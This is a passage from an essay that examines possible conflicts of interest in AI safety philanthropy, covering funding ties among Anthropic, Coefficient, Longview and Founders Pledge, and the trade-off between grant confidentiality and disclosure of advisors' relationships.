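The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. These tests are useful but imperfect. Anthropic could provide 45% of the funding and sources outside the industry the other 55%, which would satisfy the funding condition on both sides. A group that wants binding limits might grow slowly because it is badly run, or because charities face legal restrictions on lobbying.

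There is only limited evidence for the charge so far. Founders Pledge has paid for tests to help the EU regulate AI models, and Longview paid for European groups to help write the rules. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. These grants are hard to reconcile with a general bias against regulation. A bias against stopping AI altogether is more plausible, because neither the four organizations in Founders Pledge's guide nor the ECF's listed grants include a campaign to pause it. But the guide and most of those grants came before Anthropic's employees had much money to give, so the advisors' own views are a better explanation than the new wealth, though the new money could make those views harder to change.

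Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that much of Coefficient's AI funding supports a community of like-minded researchers and activists. It notes that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. The concern is reasonable because there are few grantmakers, but the split between causes doesn't demonstrate it, since a funder with no personal ties to the field could also rank AI first. The article also cites Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation as evidence that AI safety is no longer short of money, but that figure is what investors think the company is worth and doesn't show how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

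Personal ties help explain the suspicion. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what became Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which is about another such move, argued that even honorable people rationalize when it is unclear which actions raise or lower the risk. AI safety grants fit this description because a grantmaker who slightly favors a friend's company will rarely see a result that proves the decision wrong.

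Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That removes the most obvious motive for favoring the company, but the nonprofit can still give away more if Anthropic's shares rise. The couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't trace the money.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denies that it works on Anthropic's behalf. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview quoted in TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). He argues that philanthropists should pay for safeguards because governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Redwood Research, which Coefficient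 funds, is an example of what philanthropy can pay for. Its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

Berger's argument explains why philanthropy should pay, but not which donors the money should come from. TNW observes that if the next wave of funding comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would cut the budget for scrutinizing AI companies. A company under financial pressure might also take more risks, so the money could run short when outside checks were most useful. An organization such as METR, which already refuses money from AI companies, can protect itself by building reserves and limiting how much it takes from any one company's staff.

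### Confidentiality and disclosure

Donors could judge these conflicts better if advisors published more, but the advisors have good reasons not to. Confidentiality protects grantees and keeps references frank, because people are more guarded when their comments might become public. It also made outside review possible. In 2023, Longview let Giving What We Can see its grant files on the understanding that grantees would stay anonymous, and it would probably have shown much less if the researchers had intended to publish everything.

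Townsend admits that this kind of review still requires readers to take much of the researchers' judgment on trust, and that the researchers weren't sure they had struck the right balance. A donor to the Risks and Resilience Fund was trusting Giving What We Can's account of Longview's account of what unnamed experts had said, and had no way to find out whether those experts were friends of the grantee.

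Access also depends on wealth, because Longview shares its full reports only with major donors. A person giving $500 has to rely more on endorsements, which may all originate with the same few people. Some of this disparity is unavoidable, since an advisor can't share a sensitive report with thousands of people and expect it to stay private.

Grantees know a lot about how advisors behave but have good reason to keep quiet, because they may need money from the same people next year. Longview Philanthropy acknowledges this and has hired an independent service to process serious concerns anonymously. That should help Longview notice its own mistakes, but it doesn't inform donors unless Longview publishes what it hears.

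The argument for secrecy is weaker for an advisor's own conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that it generally stopped in August 2017 and took down most of the old disclosures, partly because some seemed to intrude on people's privacy. That objection is fair for personal matters, such as a romance with someone who works at a grantee, but a funding tie between two organizations is much less private. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, opens by disclosing that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. Any advisor could put a similar sentence at the top of a recommendation.

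Coefficient could instead disclose personal relationships in yearly totals, reporting how many of its AI grants involved a declared conflict, how many of those got an independent reviewer and how many led an investigator to withdraw. Finding 10 conflicts in 200 grants would reassure donors more than a written policy does. If there were 100, donors would know to look for a second opinion from outside that social circle.
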